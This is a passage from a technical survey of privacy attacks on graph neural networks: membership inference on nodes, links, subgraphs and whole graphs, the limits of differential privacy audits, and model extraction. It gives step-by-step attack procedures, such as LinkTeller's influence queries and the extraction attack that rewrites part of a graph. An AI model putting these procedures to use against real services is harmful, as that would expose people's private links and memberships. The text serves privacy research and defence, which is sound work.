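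Jamadandi and colleagues also found that memorised nodes were more vulnerable to membership inference. This is compatible with the finding that nodes resembling their neighbours are easier to attack, because that finding concerns features within one graph, whereas homophily concerns labels. A node with features similar to its neighbours' but a different label would be at risk for both reasons.

### How the owner samples the graph and what the attacker sends

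Most experiments choose the training nodes at random, which breaks up the graph. In a random 10% sample of Cora, a node has on average 0.32 links to other sampled nodes, compared with 3.9 links in the full graph, so at least two-thirds of the sampled nodes have no links. Organisations that collect real data often follow links instead, as in contact tracing. Khosla compares random sampling with one such method, snowball sampling, which starts from ten random nodes in each class and repeatedly adds up to three random neighbours of each node until the sample is large enough. A 10% snowball sample of Cora has an average of 1.68 links per node.

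Snowball sampling is more likely to pick nodes with many links because there are more ways to reach them. An attacker who knows the method can therefore guess that well-connected nodes are members before querying the model. The sample also tends to stay within a few regions of the graph, so the model trains on many similar neighbourhoods and may do worse elsewhere.

Khosla trained two-layer GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT models on 10% and 50% of the nodes of three graphs. Cora and PubMed have high homophily: on average, 83% and 79% of a node's neighbours share its label. The third graph, Chameleon, has 2,277 Wikipedia articles, sorted into five classes by monthly traffic, and the corresponding figure is only 25%. For each trained model, Khosla varied the edges available at the time of the query:

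- **Original:** the edges among training nodes and the edges among test nodes, but none between the two groups.
- **Full:** every edge in the graph.
- **None:** no edges, so the model sees only the node's own features.

In these experiments, Khosla gives the attacker the true membership of some of the target model's own nodes, so the attacker does not need a shadow model. The attacker trains a classifier on those nodes' prediction vectors and losses, then uses it to guess the membership of the remaining nodes. A real attacker would rarely have such labels, so the results are better evidence of which conditions raise or lower the leakage than of how well an outsider would do.

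The table gives membership advantages for the attacker with the least information, who knows the membership of 10% of the nodes. Each cell lists the results with original, full and no edges, in that order.

| Graph, training share and sampling | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 10%, random | 0.76 / 0.24 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.71 / 0.22 / 0.61 |
| Cora, 10%, snowball | 0.66 / 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.84 / 0.61 / 0.53 | 0.83 / 0.44 / 0.42 |
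| Cora, 50%, random | 0.27 / 0.08 / 0.24 | 0.48 / 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.46 / 0.11 / 0.17 |
| Cora, 50%, snowball | 0.38 / 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.63 / 0.43 / 0.31 | 0.57 / 0.34 / 0.21 |
| Chameleon, 10%, random | 0.73 / 0.13 / 0.56 | 0.91 / 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.85 / 0.14 / 0.48 |
| Chameleon, 10%, snowball | 0.80 / 0.19 / 0.55 | 0.95 / 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.16 / 0.39 |
| Chameleon, 50%, random | 0.47 / 0.13 / 0.35 | 0.79 / 0.57 / 0.46 | 0.75 / 0.12 / 0.18 |
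| Chameleon, 50%, snowball | 0.62 / 0.27 / 0.37 | 0.85 / 0.56 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.16 / 0.17 |
| PubMed, 10%, random | 0.27 / 0.03 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.03 / 0.15 |
| PubMed, 10%, snowball | 0.27 / 0.32 / 0.16 | 0.32 / 0.23 / 0.15 | 0.23 / 0.19 / 0.15 |
| PubMed, 50%, random | 0.03 / 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.01 / 0.02 |
| PubMed, 50%, snowball | 0.16 / 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.40 / 0.07 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.07 / 0.04 |

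Revealing more membership labels to the attacker strengthens the attack but mostly doesn't change how the edge settings rank. For the GCN on a random 10% of Cora, an attacker who knows the membership of 80% of the nodes has an advantage of 0.88 with the original edges, 0.75 with no edges and 0.35 with full edges.

Original edges give the highest advantage in 34 of the 36 cases. But an outsider usually can't construct these queries, because leaving out exactly the edges between members and non-members requires knowing who the members are. The highest figures therefore apply mainly where the two groups are already unconnected, such as patients in two separate towns.

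Adding the edges that were missing during training often makes members harder to identify. For the GCN trained on a random 10% of Chameleon, using all the edges cut the attack's advantage from 0.73 to 0.13. It also cut accuracy on the training nodes from 95% to 57%, because each member's representation then included messages from neighbours that were absent during training and mostly have different labels. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own representation separate from the average of its neighbours, so it loses less of the node's signal. Its training accuracy stayed at 93% and the advantage at 0.70.

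GraphSAGE was vulnerable to membership inference in Khosla's experiments, which used every neighbour, but Olatunji and colleagues had earlier found it hard to attack on large, dense graphs. Their version sampled a few neighbours at each layer, and the attack weakened as they sampled fewer. The protection they found may therefore have come from the sampling rather than from GraphSAGE's way of combining representations.

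An attacker who can choose between full edges and none would usually do better without edges against a GCN or GAT trained on a random sample, but with full edges against GraphSAGE. He and colleagues, however, found that their 0-hop attack beat the 2-hop attack against GraphSAGE as well. The results may differ because their classifier used only the two largest probabilities, while Khosla's also used the loss.

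Snowball sampling increased the advantage in 14 of the 18 comparisons with original edges. The largest change was for GraphSAGE trained on half of PubMed, where the advantage rose from 0.05 to 0.40. An owner who tests a model on random samples but trains the deployed version on linked records could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

### Why a larger accuracy gap can go with less leakage

In Khosla's results, the attacker's advantage often does not rise and fall with the gap between training and test accuracy, as it would if overfitting explained the leak. The table compares two GCNs, again for an attacker who knows the membership of 10% of the nodes.

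| Model and edges in the query | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 10%, random: original | 98.7% | 77.8% | 21 | 0.76 |
| Cora, 10%, random: full | 95.8% | 79.9% | 16 | 0.24 |
| Cora, 10%, random: none | 99.0% | 62.1% | 37 | 0.63 |
| PubMed, 50%, snowball: original | 88.7% | 85.3% | 3.5 | 0.16 |
| PubMed, 50%, snowball: full | 88.9% | 87.1% | 1.7 | 0.26 |
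| PubMed, 50%, snowball: none | 86.5% | 84.8% | 1.7 | 0.04 |

On Cora, removing the edges widened the gap from 21 to 37 points but reduced the advantage from 0.76 to 0.63. This can happen because the gap depends only on whether the most probable label is correct, whereas the attacker also sees how probable it is. Suppose a model with the original edges gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for every member and 0.80 for every non-member. It classifies every node correctly, so the gap is zero, but a threshold of 0.90 separates the groups perfectly, so the advantage is 1. Suppose that without edges the probability is 0.70 for all members and 60% of non-members, and 0.30 for the other non-members, which the model misclassifies. The gap is now 40 points, but the best attack flags all the members and 60% of the non-members, so the advantage is 0.40.

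The gap between training and test accuracy sets a minimum advantage for an attacker who knows the true labels, because guessing "member" whenever the model is right gives an advantage equal to the gap. On Cora, this simple attack would achieve an advantage of 0.21 with the original edges and 0.37 without edges. Both actual advantages were higher because the attack classifier also used the model's output probabilities. Narrowing the gap weakens the simple attack, but those probabilities may still reveal membership.

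On PubMed, adding the edges between members and non-members halved the gap to 1.7 points but raised the advantage from 0.16 to 0.26, whereas full edges usually lower it. With no edges, the gap was the same but the advantage was only 0.04. Khosla reports this exception for GCNs with snowball sampling but does not explain it. The attack may be detecting how many links a node has. Snowball sampling selects well-connected nodes, and the full graph reveals their links. A GCN takes a weighted sum whose total weight varies with the number of links, so its predictions may reveal that number. GraphSAGE and GAT use averages, and the attack's advantage against them with full edges was only 0.07. If this explanation is right, the attack succeeds here partly because of which nodes the owner selected, even if the model has memorised little about them.

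### When attack success cannot test a privacy guarantee

An owner can train a model with differential privacy (DP), which adds noise to limit how much any one record can affect the result. A training algorithm $A$ satisfies DP with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and any set $R$ of possible models,

$$P(A(S) \in R) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(A(S') \in R) + \delta$$

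Smaller values mean stronger protection. Auditors often use membership inference to check whether an algorithm keeps to its stated ε. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, prove that if all records come independently from the same distribution, the membership advantage of any attack is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

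With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attack's advantage can be at most 0.46. Attack success therefore gives a lower bound on ε. If an attack has a true advantage of 0.60, the formula implies that ε is at least ln(1.6/0.4), or about 1.39, so the developer's claim that ε = 1 must be false.

The conclusion fails if members differ from non-members for reasons that predate training. Suppose all the members come from one hospital and all the non-members from others. DP limits what the model reveals about each patient, but the model can still learn what thousands of the hospital's records have in common. The attacker can then recognise members by their hospital. Humphries and colleagues tested ordinary neural networks on six datasets of separate records. When they used clustering to make members and non-members as different as possible, existing attacks could identify membership perfectly, even against models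 trained with DP. They stress that DP is not broken, since its guarantee does not cover what many records share.

The proof of the bound relies on exchangeability, which means that swapping a member with a non-member must leave the joint probability of all the records unchanged. Khosla shows that inductive training on a graph can violate this condition even if the owner picks the nodes at random. This happens because a node's record includes its features, label and neighbourhood, and the neighbourhood depends on which other nodes the owner picked.

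Take three nodes in a line, with *a* linked to *b* and *b* linked to *c*. The owner picks *a* and *b* for training, and each record lists only neighbours in the training set. The records then contain these lists:

- *a* (member): *b*
- *b* (member): *a*
- *c* (non-member): *b*

Swapping *a* and *c* while keeping the lists as they are would make *b* and *c* the members, but the record for *b* would still list *a* and not *c*. This can't happen, because the record for *b* would have listed *c* if *b* and *c* had been the training nodes. The original arrangement has positive probability and the swapped one has zero, so the records are not exchangeable. The owner was just as likely to pick *b* and *c* as *a* and *b*, so the asymmetry comes entirely from the neighbourhoods. Anyone who saw these records could identify the non-member without querying the model.

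Snowball sampling adds a further asymmetry because each node's inclusion depends on the nodes that the sampling reached before it. Suppose an attacker wants to determine whether a node *v* is a member and already knows the starting nodes and all the other members. If the sampling could have reached one of those members only through *v*, then *v* must be a member too, and adding noise during training cannot hide this. In the transductive setting, random selection preserves exchangeability because training uses the full graph whichever nodes the owner picks, but snowball sampling breaks it there as well.

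A high membership advantage against a GNN therefore does not prove that its ε is larger than the developer claims. Khosla's theorem shows only that the usual proof no longer rules out an attack exceeding the limit, not that any particular attack has done so. The people in the data may care little about the distinction, since an attack that identifies them through the sampling harms them just as much.

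An auditor who can retrain the model can instead fix all the other training records and toss a coin to decide which of two records completes the dataset. Humphries and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for this test, without assuming anything about how the records are related. On a graph, however, replacing a node also replaces its edges, so the DP guarantee must cover the node and its edges. The test also requires many training runs, which an outsider with access to a single deployed model cannot carry out.

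### Counting the sampling as part of the risk

Yıldırım and Khosla (2026), in *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, propose a definition of privacy that takes account of how the owner chose the training nodes. They assume that the attacker knows the whole graph, all features and labels, the sampling method and the training algorithm, but not which nodes the owner sampled. Let $\gamma_i$ be the probability that the sampling picks node *i*. After seeing the output *w*, which could be the trained model or its predictions, the attacker's odds that the node is a member are

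$$\frac{P(\text{member} \mid w)}{P(\text{non-member} \mid w)} = \frac{\gamma_i}{1-\gamma_i} \times \frac{f_i(w \mid \text{member})}{f_i(w \mid \text{non-member})}$$

Here $f_i$ gives the probability of the output in each case. As in BASE, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, but each node has its own prior instead of a shared λ.

Suppose the sampling picks one node with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5, and the output gives a likelihood ratio of 9 for both. The first node's prior odds of membership are 1/9, so its posterior odds are 1 and the attacker puts its probability of membership at 50%. The second node's prior odds are 1, so its posterior odds are 9 and the probability is 90%. A definition that limits only the likelihood ratio would treat the two nodes as equally well protected.

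An algorithm satisfies Bayesian Membership Privacy (BMP) with parameters $\varepsilon_L$ and $\varepsilon_R$ if the posterior odds lie between $e^{-\varepsilon_L}$ and $e^{\varepsilon_R}$ for every node and every possible output. The upper bound limits an attacker's confidence that someone is a member, and the lower bound limits confidence that someone is not. Owners can set the two bounds separately because the harms differ. For example, membership is sensitive if a platform trained the model on users it had flagged as vulnerable, while non-membership may be sensitive if a company trained it on employees it was considering for promotion.

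The sampling alone sets a lower bound on $\varepsilon_R$. If it picks some node with probability 0.9, that node's prior odds are 9, so $\varepsilon_R$ must be at least ln 9, about 2.2, even if the owner publishes only random noise. Yıldırım and Khosla accept this because they treat sampling as part of the algorithm. To measure how much the model itself added to the risk, an owner would still need to compare the posterior with the prior.

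They estimated these privacy parameters for GCN and GAT models on Cora and CiteSeer, using random and snowball samples of 25% and 50%. For each configuration, they trained 1,000 models on fresh samples. They treated each model in turn as the target and used the others as shadow models in an attack like LiRA that also accounted for the node's prior odds. Finally, they used a statistical model to estimate the parameters from the attack's error counts.

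The table shows median estimates for GCNs trained on 25% of Cora and queried with full edges. Brackets give the 5th to 95th percentiles. The third column gives the parameter for a definition that limits only the likelihood ratio. Yıldırım and Khosla made the noisy versions by adding noise to the parameters of the last layer.

| Sampling and model | $\varepsilon_R$ for BMP | ε for the likelihood ratio alone |
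|---|---|---|
| Random, no noise | 5.4 (4.2–8.2) | 4.5 (4.2–4.8) |
| Random, noise | 3.2 (2.7–5.9) | 3.2 (3.1–3.3) |
| Snowball, no noise | 6.1 (5.1–8.8) | 11 (9.9–13) |
| Snowball, noise | 4.7 (4.2–5.7) | 11 (9.4–13) |

Noise reduced $\varepsilon_R$, but even a value of 3.2 allows posterior odds of about 25, or a 96% probability of membership, for the most exposed node. With snowball sampling, the likelihood-ratio parameter was much higher than $\varepsilon_R$. The nodes with the most revealing outputs tended to be ones the sampling rarely picked, so their low prior odds offset part of the evidence. On average across the settings, snowball sampling increased the risk on Cora but slightly reduced it on CiteSeer.

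These estimates are rough. With random sampling of 25%, every node has prior odds of about 1/3, so $\varepsilon_R$ should be about 1.1 lower than the likelihood-ratio parameter. The table instead shows it 0.9 higher without noise and equal with noise. The values around 11 are also hard to verify. They correspond to likelihood ratios of about 60,000, and 1,000 models are too few to measure the small error rates involved, so these values depend heavily on the assumptions of the statistical model. Yıldırım and Khosla leave the development of a training method designed to guarantee BMP to future work.

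## Inferring the membership of links, subgraphs and whole graphs

An attacker who already knows that two people are in the training graph may want to know whether they are connected. Other attackers may want to know whether four accounts form a closed group, or whether a company trained its model on a certain molecule. A node classifier makes no predictions about links or groups, so the attacker has to combine its predictions for several nodes. A graph classifier makes a single prediction for the whole molecule, with no neighbours' predictions to compare it with.

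### Why linked nodes get similar predictions

*Disparate Vulnerability in Link Inference Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2023) defines link-level membership inference as inferring whether a given link was in the training graph. Message passing leaves a trace of such links. Suppose a layer averages values as in the introduction's example. Node *u* has value 2 and a neighbour with value 4, and node *w* has value 8 and a neighbour with value 6. If *u* and *w* are not linked, their new values are 3 and 7. If they are linked, *u* gets (2 + 4 + 8)/3, or about 4.67, and *w* gets (8 + 6 + 2)/3, or about 5.33. The link reduces the difference between them from 4 to about 0.67.

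In *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*, He, Jia and colleagues (2020) built the first attack that uses this effect. They attacked transductive GCNs, which return a prediction vector for any node identifier. In the simplest version, the attacker measures the distance between two nodes' prediction vectors and calls the pair linked if the distance is small. Of the eight distances they tried, correlation distance (one minus the correlation between the two vectors) worked best on every graph.

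An attacker who also has a shadow graph or some of the target graph's links can do better by training a classifier on node pairs they know to be linked or unlinked. The table gives AUCs for CiteSeer and for ENZYMES, a dataset of protein graphs.

| What the attacker has | CiteSeer | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction vectors only | 0.959 | 0.635 |
| Also the best of seven shadow graphs | 0.965 | 0.747 |
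| Also half of the target graph's links, but no shadow graph | 0.973 | 0.882 |
| Also half of the links and all node features | 0.981 | 0.891 |

These tests used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, but real links are rare. CiteSeer has 3,312 nodes and 4,732 links, so only about one pair in 1,160 is linked. When He, Jia and colleagues sorted CiteSeer's test pairs into a near and a far cluster, the near cluster contained 99.1% of the links, and 78.8% of its pairs were linked. This implies an FPR of about 27%, so an attacker who tested every pair in the graph would get nearly 1.5 million false alarms along with about 4,700 real links. The attack is much more useful for checking a pair the attacker already suspects is linked.

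### Links that an attacker could have guessed

Two articles about the same subject are more likely to cite each other, so an attacker can guess some links from node features without querying the model. He, Jia and colleagues found that the distance between two nodes' features predicted links better than the distance between their prediction vectors on all five chemical datasets and one of the three citation graphs. On CiteSeer the prediction vectors did better, but features alone had an AUC of 0.878.

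Bayes's rule separates the two sources of evidence. If *x* stands for the features of both nodes and *p* for their prediction vectors, the attacker's odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{link} \mid x, p)}{P(\text{no link} \mid x, p)} = \frac{P(\text{link} \mid x)}{P(\text{no link} \mid x)} \times \frac{P(p \mid \text{link}, x)}{P(p \mid \text{no link}, x)}$$

Only the last factor comes from the model. Suppose the features of one pair already make a link 80% likely, and the model's outputs multiply the odds by 1.25, which raises the probability only to 83%. For another pair, the features make a link 1% likely and the outputs multiply the odds by 99, which raises the probability to 50%. The attacker is less sure of the second link but has learned far more about it from the model.

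He, Jia and colleagues tried to isolate the GNN's contribution with a reference model, an MLP trained on the same features and labels but without edges. The attacker measures the distance between two nodes' prediction vectors under each model, then subtracts the MLP distance from the GNN distance. If the predictions are close only under the GNN, the edges probably made them similar.

Even this comparison does not show that the attack detects training on a particular link, because every real link in the tests was also in the training graph. An auditor could check for this by removing some real links before training, then testing whether the attack can tell the remaining links from the removed ones. If the removed links were chosen at random, both groups would be equally predictable from features.

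Later attacks focus on links that are harder to guess. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) combines prediction vectors with node features and measures of graph proximity, and finds "surprising" links that ordinary link prediction misses. *LinkThief* (Zhang, 2024) targets links between nodes with dissimilar prediction vectors, but the attacker needs part of the target graph as well as a shadow graph. *DM4Steal* (2024) uses a diffusion model, which learns to generate graphs, and adapts it to six combinations of attacker knowledge.

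*Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still uses the original attack for its audit, with Manhattan and Euclidean distances. Correlation distance worked better in the original experiments, so an audit that uses only the other two could underestimate the leak.

### Changing one node and watching another

Instead of comparing predictions, an attacker can test whether changing one node affects another. Wu, Long and colleagues (2021), in *LinkTeller*, consider a company in which one department holds users' features and another holds their social connections. The second department trains a GNN and answers the first department's queries without revealing the edges. An attacker in the first department can proceed as follows:

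1. The attacker queries the model about all the nodes of interest and records the prediction vectors.
2. The attacker multiplies the features of one node *v* by 1 + Δ, where Δ is small, and repeats the query.
3. For every other node *u*, the attacker divides the change in its prediction vector by Δ. The length of the result is the influence of *v* on *u*.
4. The attacker repeats this for every node, ranks the pairs by influence and labels the top *m* as linked, where *m* is a guess at the number of links.

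Testing for links among 500 nodes this way takes 501 queries, each covering all 500 nodes. Wu, Long and colleagues prove that in a one-layer GCN, if one node influences another, the two are linked. With two layers, nodes that only share a neighbour can also influence each other.

Linked nodes usually influence each other more than unlinked nodes do, but not always. In the introduction's two-layer averaging example, *v* was linked to *a* (value 4), and *a* was linked to *c* (value 12). Raising *a* by 1% changes the final value of *v* by about 0.009, while raising *c* by 1% changes it by about 0.013. Although *c* is not linked to *v*, it has more influence because its value is larger.

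The table shows LinkTeller's precision and recall for links among 500 random nodes from two friendship graphs from the streaming site Twitch and a protein graph (PPI). The columns show how the attacker's guess at the number of links compares with the true number.

| Graph | Half | Correct | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, Russia | 87.9%; 48.1% | 71.8%; 78.5% | 43.5%; 95.0% |
| Twitch, France | 95.0%; 44.3% | 84.1%; 78.2% | 51.3%; 95.3% |
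| PPI | 99.5%; 51.5% | 89.5%; 91.9% | 49.0%; 100% |

These figures cover all 124,750 pairs, with links as rare as in the sampled graph, unlike the balanced tests of the similarity attack. On the full set of pairs, the similarity attack's precision never exceeded 0.3%. LinkTeller was weaker on Flickr. When the attacker guessed that there were a quarter as many links as there really were, its precision was 64% for random nodes but only 15% for well-connected ones.

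In the Twitch experiment, Wu, Long and colleagues trained the model on Spanish users and then recovered friendships among Russian and French users. Those links were not in the training data, but the service had stored them and used them to answer queries. The attack therefore reveals the graph used to answer queries, which is also the training graph only in the transductive setting. It would not work against a service where the caller supplies the edges. Random neighbour sampling, the default in Amazon's Neptune, would also hide small changes in the answers unless the attacker repeated each query many times and averaged the results.

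### Small groups and large fragments

Some private information involves more than one link. *Subgraph Structure Membership Inference Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (Wang and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a dating network, where a path from *A* to *B* to *C* reveals that *B* is involved with two people. The attacker chooses three or four nodes and tries to determine whether they form a clique (every pair is linked), a path through all of them, or neither.

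The attacker measures the similarity of every pair of prediction vectors in three ways, sorts the results for each measure and gives them to a classifier trained on a shadow model. Three nodes form three pairs, so the classifier receives nine numbers. Sorting makes the order of the nodes irrelevant, and the number of inputs does not depend on the number of classes, so the classifier can transfer to a different kind of graph.

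Against transductive GNNs on three graphs, the attack was right 52% to 75% of the time for three nodes and 46% to 60% for four, compared with 33% for random guessing. But it correctly identified three-node paths, the structure in the dating example, only 35% to 50% of the time on the two social networks. Two linked nodes can resemble a third that is linked to neither, so a single link can look like a path. The test sets also contained equal numbers of cliques, paths and other groups, whereas only about one in four million random groups of three in CiteSeer is a clique.

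Wang and Wang also tried inferring each link separately and choosing the most probable combination. For three nodes, this was right only 25% to 37% of the time, which they attribute to accumulating errors. That may not fully explain the result, because an attacker who classified each link correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three links right 73% of the time. The link attack may rank pairs well but poorly estimate the probabilities that this method multiplies together.

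Larger fragments of a graph can leak through its embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the whole graph. Owners sometimes share embeddings because they seem to hide the original structure. In *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether an attacker with a graph's embedding can tell if the graph contains a particular subgraph. The attacker needs similar graphs and query access to the embedding model. The attacker cuts a subgraph from each of these graphs, pairs it with the embedding of either that graph or another one, and trains a classifier to recognise the true pairs. The classifier includes its own GNN, which converts the subgraph into an embedding so it can be compared with the graph's.

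The attack had an AUC of up to 0.98 on DD, a set of protein graphs. The attacked graphs were not used to train the embedding model, so the attack reveals the contents of a graph passed through the model rather than training membership. The task may be easier than it sounds because the false subgraphs came from other graphs, so a classifier could succeed by recognising general differences between proteins. A harder test would use false subgraphs that differ from the real ones by only a few edges. The subgraphs contained 20% to 80% of the graph's nodes, so the results do not apply to small chemical groups.

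### Whole graphs

When each record is a separate graph, such as a molecule, no messages pass between records, so comparing two records' predictions does not reveal whether either is a member. The attacker has to rely on how confidently the model classifies the candidate, as with models that do not use graphs. If the owner chose the molecules independently from one population, the usual DP limit on membership advantage applies again.

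Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested two attacks in *Adapting Membership Inference Attacks to GNN for Graph Classification*. The training-based attack follows the same steps as the shadow-model attack on nodes, but its records are whole graphs. The table shows some of its results. The membership advantages are calculated from precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of members and non-members.

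| Dataset and model | Training–test accuracy gap (points) | Precision | Recall | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD (proteins), GateGCN | 37 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| DD (proteins), GIN | 39 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| NCI (chemical compounds), GCN | 38 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| PROTEINS, GIN | 4 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Wu, Yang and colleagues conclude that overfitting is the most important factor in the attack's success. The attack improved as they trained a model for longer and the model's accuracy gap grew, while the number of nodes and edges in the graphs made almost no difference. Overfitting does not explain why GateGCN, a GCN with learned gates on its edges, leaked much more than GIN on the same proteins. But GIN may not be as safe as this result suggests, because its accuracy gap alone would give an attacker who knows the true labels an advantage of 0.39, almost twice that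 of the training-based attack.

The threshold-based attack needs no attack classifier. The attacker calculates a confidence measure from the model's output and flags the graph as a member if the model is confident enough. The best measure was the loss, calculated with the predicted label because the attacker does not know the true one. For GateGCN on DD, it gave an F1 score of 0.845 (F1 combines precision and recall). For GIN, the scores on four datasets were between 0.665 and 0.674. Flagging every graph would score 0.667 if half were members, so these scores do not show that the attack worked. Thresholds also transferred poorly between kinds of data, whereas the training-based attack still worked with shadow graphs from another field.

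More recent attacks need less information or target other kinds of models. Dai and Lu (2025), in *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, test how stable a graph's predicted label is, as the label-only attack does for nodes. Their attack reached an accuracy of up to 82.5%, close to that of attacks that use probabilities. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) extends membership inference to models that generate graphs, with an AUC of up to 0.951 on the molecule dataset MUTAG.

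### What the attacker needs and who is harmed

| Target | What the attacker needs | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Link, by similarity | Prediction vectors for both nodes; known links help most | Both people, if the link is private |
| Link, by influence | Features of the nodes, repeated queries and a service that stores the edges | Both people, even if neither was in the training data |
| Small group | Prediction vectors for every node and a shadow graph | Everyone in the group, especially a person who connects the others |
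| Large fragment | An embedding, a candidate fragment, similar graphs and access to the embedding model | The owner of the graph, or the people it describes |
| Whole graph | The complete candidate graph, and shadow graphs or a suitable threshold | The owner, or the person the graph describes |

A person cannot fully control the risk to their own links, because each link is also part of someone else's record. With whole graphs, the harm depends on what the graph represents. If it is a patient's brain network, a successful attack can reveal that the patient took part in a study. If it is a molecule, the victim is usually a company. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* describes drug structures as valuable assets for companies because they are so expensive to discover. A competitor must already have a structure to submit it as a query, so the attack can't reveal a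 compound the competitor has never seen. It can confirm that the company trained on a known compound and so probably has an interest in it.

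## Copying a graph model from its answers

To copy a GNN, the attacker assembles a query graph, submits it to the target model and trains a surrogate on the same graph, using the target's answers as labels. The attacker may lack some of the features and edges that affect those answers, so much of the research on extracting GNNs is about how to fill in what is missing.

### Training the surrogate

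Let $f(n)_c$ be the probability that the target model gives to class $c$ for node $n$, and $g(n)_c$ the surrogate's probability for the same class. If the service returns whole prediction vectors, the attacker adjusts the surrogate's weights to minimise the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_n \sum_c f(n)_c \ln g(n)_c$$

If the service returns only the predicted label $y(n)$, the attacker minimises

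$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\sum_n \ln g(n)_{y(n)}$$

Suppose the target model gives a node the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first loss, which uses all three of the target's probabilities, is 0.93. It falls to its minimum of 0.90 when the surrogate matches them, so training lowers the 0.7. The second loss, which uses only the target's most likely class, is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. It approaches zero as the surrogate becomes certain of that class, so training raises the 0.7. Some attacks minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two prediction vectors. This differs from the first loss only by an amount that depends on the target model's answers, so the same surrogate predictions minimise both.

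Prediction vectors contain more information than labels, but they do not always produce a better copy. DeFazio and Ramesh (2020), in *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks*, were surprised to find that their surrogate reached higher fidelity when they reduced each vector to its most probable class. One possible reason is that fidelity depends only on the top class, whereas training on full vectors also makes the surrogate match the probabilities of the other classes. Adding the nodes' true labels to the loss did not improve fidelity.

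### Agreement, accuracy and weights

A surrogate with 90% fidelity to a target model with 80% accuracy can have any accuracy from 70% to 90%. On 100 test nodes, the target model classifies 80 correctly, and the two models disagree on 10. The surrogate classifies 70 nodes correctly if the target model is right on all 10 of those nodes, and 90 if the surrogate is right on all 10. In general, for a target model with accuracy $a$ and a surrogate with fidelity $F$, the surrogate's accuracy lies between $a - (1 - F)$ and $a + (1 - F)$, within the limits of 0 and 1.

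A surrogate can be less or more accurate than its target. Wu, Yang and colleagues report both cases in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2022). On PubMed, the target was 80.0% accurate, and one surrogate had 89.0% fidelity but only 73.6% accuracy, so in more than half of their disagreements the target was right and the surrogate was wrong. On Cora, another surrogate was slightly more accurate than its target (83.2% against 81.6%), although the two disagreed on 19% of the test nodes.

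Neither measure shows that the attacker has recovered the target model's weights, although exact recovery is possible for some very simple models. SGC, the GCN without non-linear functions, combines the features in a node's neighbourhood into one list of numbers $s$ and then applies one list of weights $w_c$ for each class. Leaving out any constant terms, the answers satisfy

$$\ln \frac{f(n)_1}{f(n)_2} = s \cdot (w_1 - w_2)$$

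An attacker who knows the neighbourhood can calculate $s$, so each answer gives one linear equation for each pair of classes. With Cora's 1,433 features, 1,433 suitably varied queries would be enough to calculate the differences between the classes' weights, which determine every prediction. This method requires exact probabilities and fails if the model has non-linear functions between its layers. Jagielski and colleagues found a way to build an exactly equivalent copy of an ordinary network with one hidden layer. DeFazio and Ramesh leave extending Jagielski and colleagues' method to GNNs for future work, and the attacks in the rest of this section copy only the model's behaviour.

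### An attacker inside the graph

DeFazio and Ramesh consider a service that runs on a live graph, such as a social network. The attacker controls one node and everything within two steps of it, and can change these nodes' features and edges. The rest of the graph is out of reach. To learn how the model treats every class, the attacker repeatedly disguises this small region:

1. The attacker picks a class and draws new features for every node in the region, using prior knowledge of how often each feature occurs in that class.
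2. The attacker links all the nodes in the region to one another, so that messages from outside have less influence on them.
3. The attacker records the target model's answers for the region.
4. The attacker repeats this for each class, as many times as the query budget allows.
5. The attacker puts all the versions side by side as separate parts of one large graph and trains the surrogate on it.

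The answers still depend partly on nodes three and four steps from the centre, which the attacker cannot see, so the attacker adds invented nodes to the surrogate's training graph. If the target model gives a node at the edge of the region a higher probability for some class than it gives the central node, the attacker assumes that unseen neighbours belong to that class. The number of invented neighbours is twice the probability difference times the node's number of links. For example, with a difference of 0.5 and four links, the attacker adds four nodes with features typical of that class.

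The target models were two-layer GCNs for Cora and PubMed. On Cora, surrogates built with ten versions per class had an average fidelity of 77% across ten starting nodes, although the attacker controlled only 1.7% of the graph on average. Small regions needed more versions. For a region of 13 nodes, fidelity was 36% with one version per class, 81% with ten and 82% with a hundred.

These results depend on assumptions that favour the attacker. DeFazio and Ramesh calculated the feature frequencies for each class from the dataset, so the attacker began with a summary of the whole labelled graph. The attacker also had to create a hundred versions of the region for each of Cora's seven classes. That means rewriting the region 700 times, each time linking every node in it to every other. They acknowledge that an operator would find this highly suspicious, and that a two-step region in a social network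 could include about 10,000 people.

### Seven levels of knowledge

Wu and colleagues assume instead that the attacker does not change the graph and collects predicted labels for some of its nodes. They define seven settings according to whether the attacker knows features, edges or a labelled shadow graph. The target models were again two-layer GCNs. The attacker obtained answers for about 25% of the nodes in settings 0 to 2 and about 10% in settings 4 to 6.

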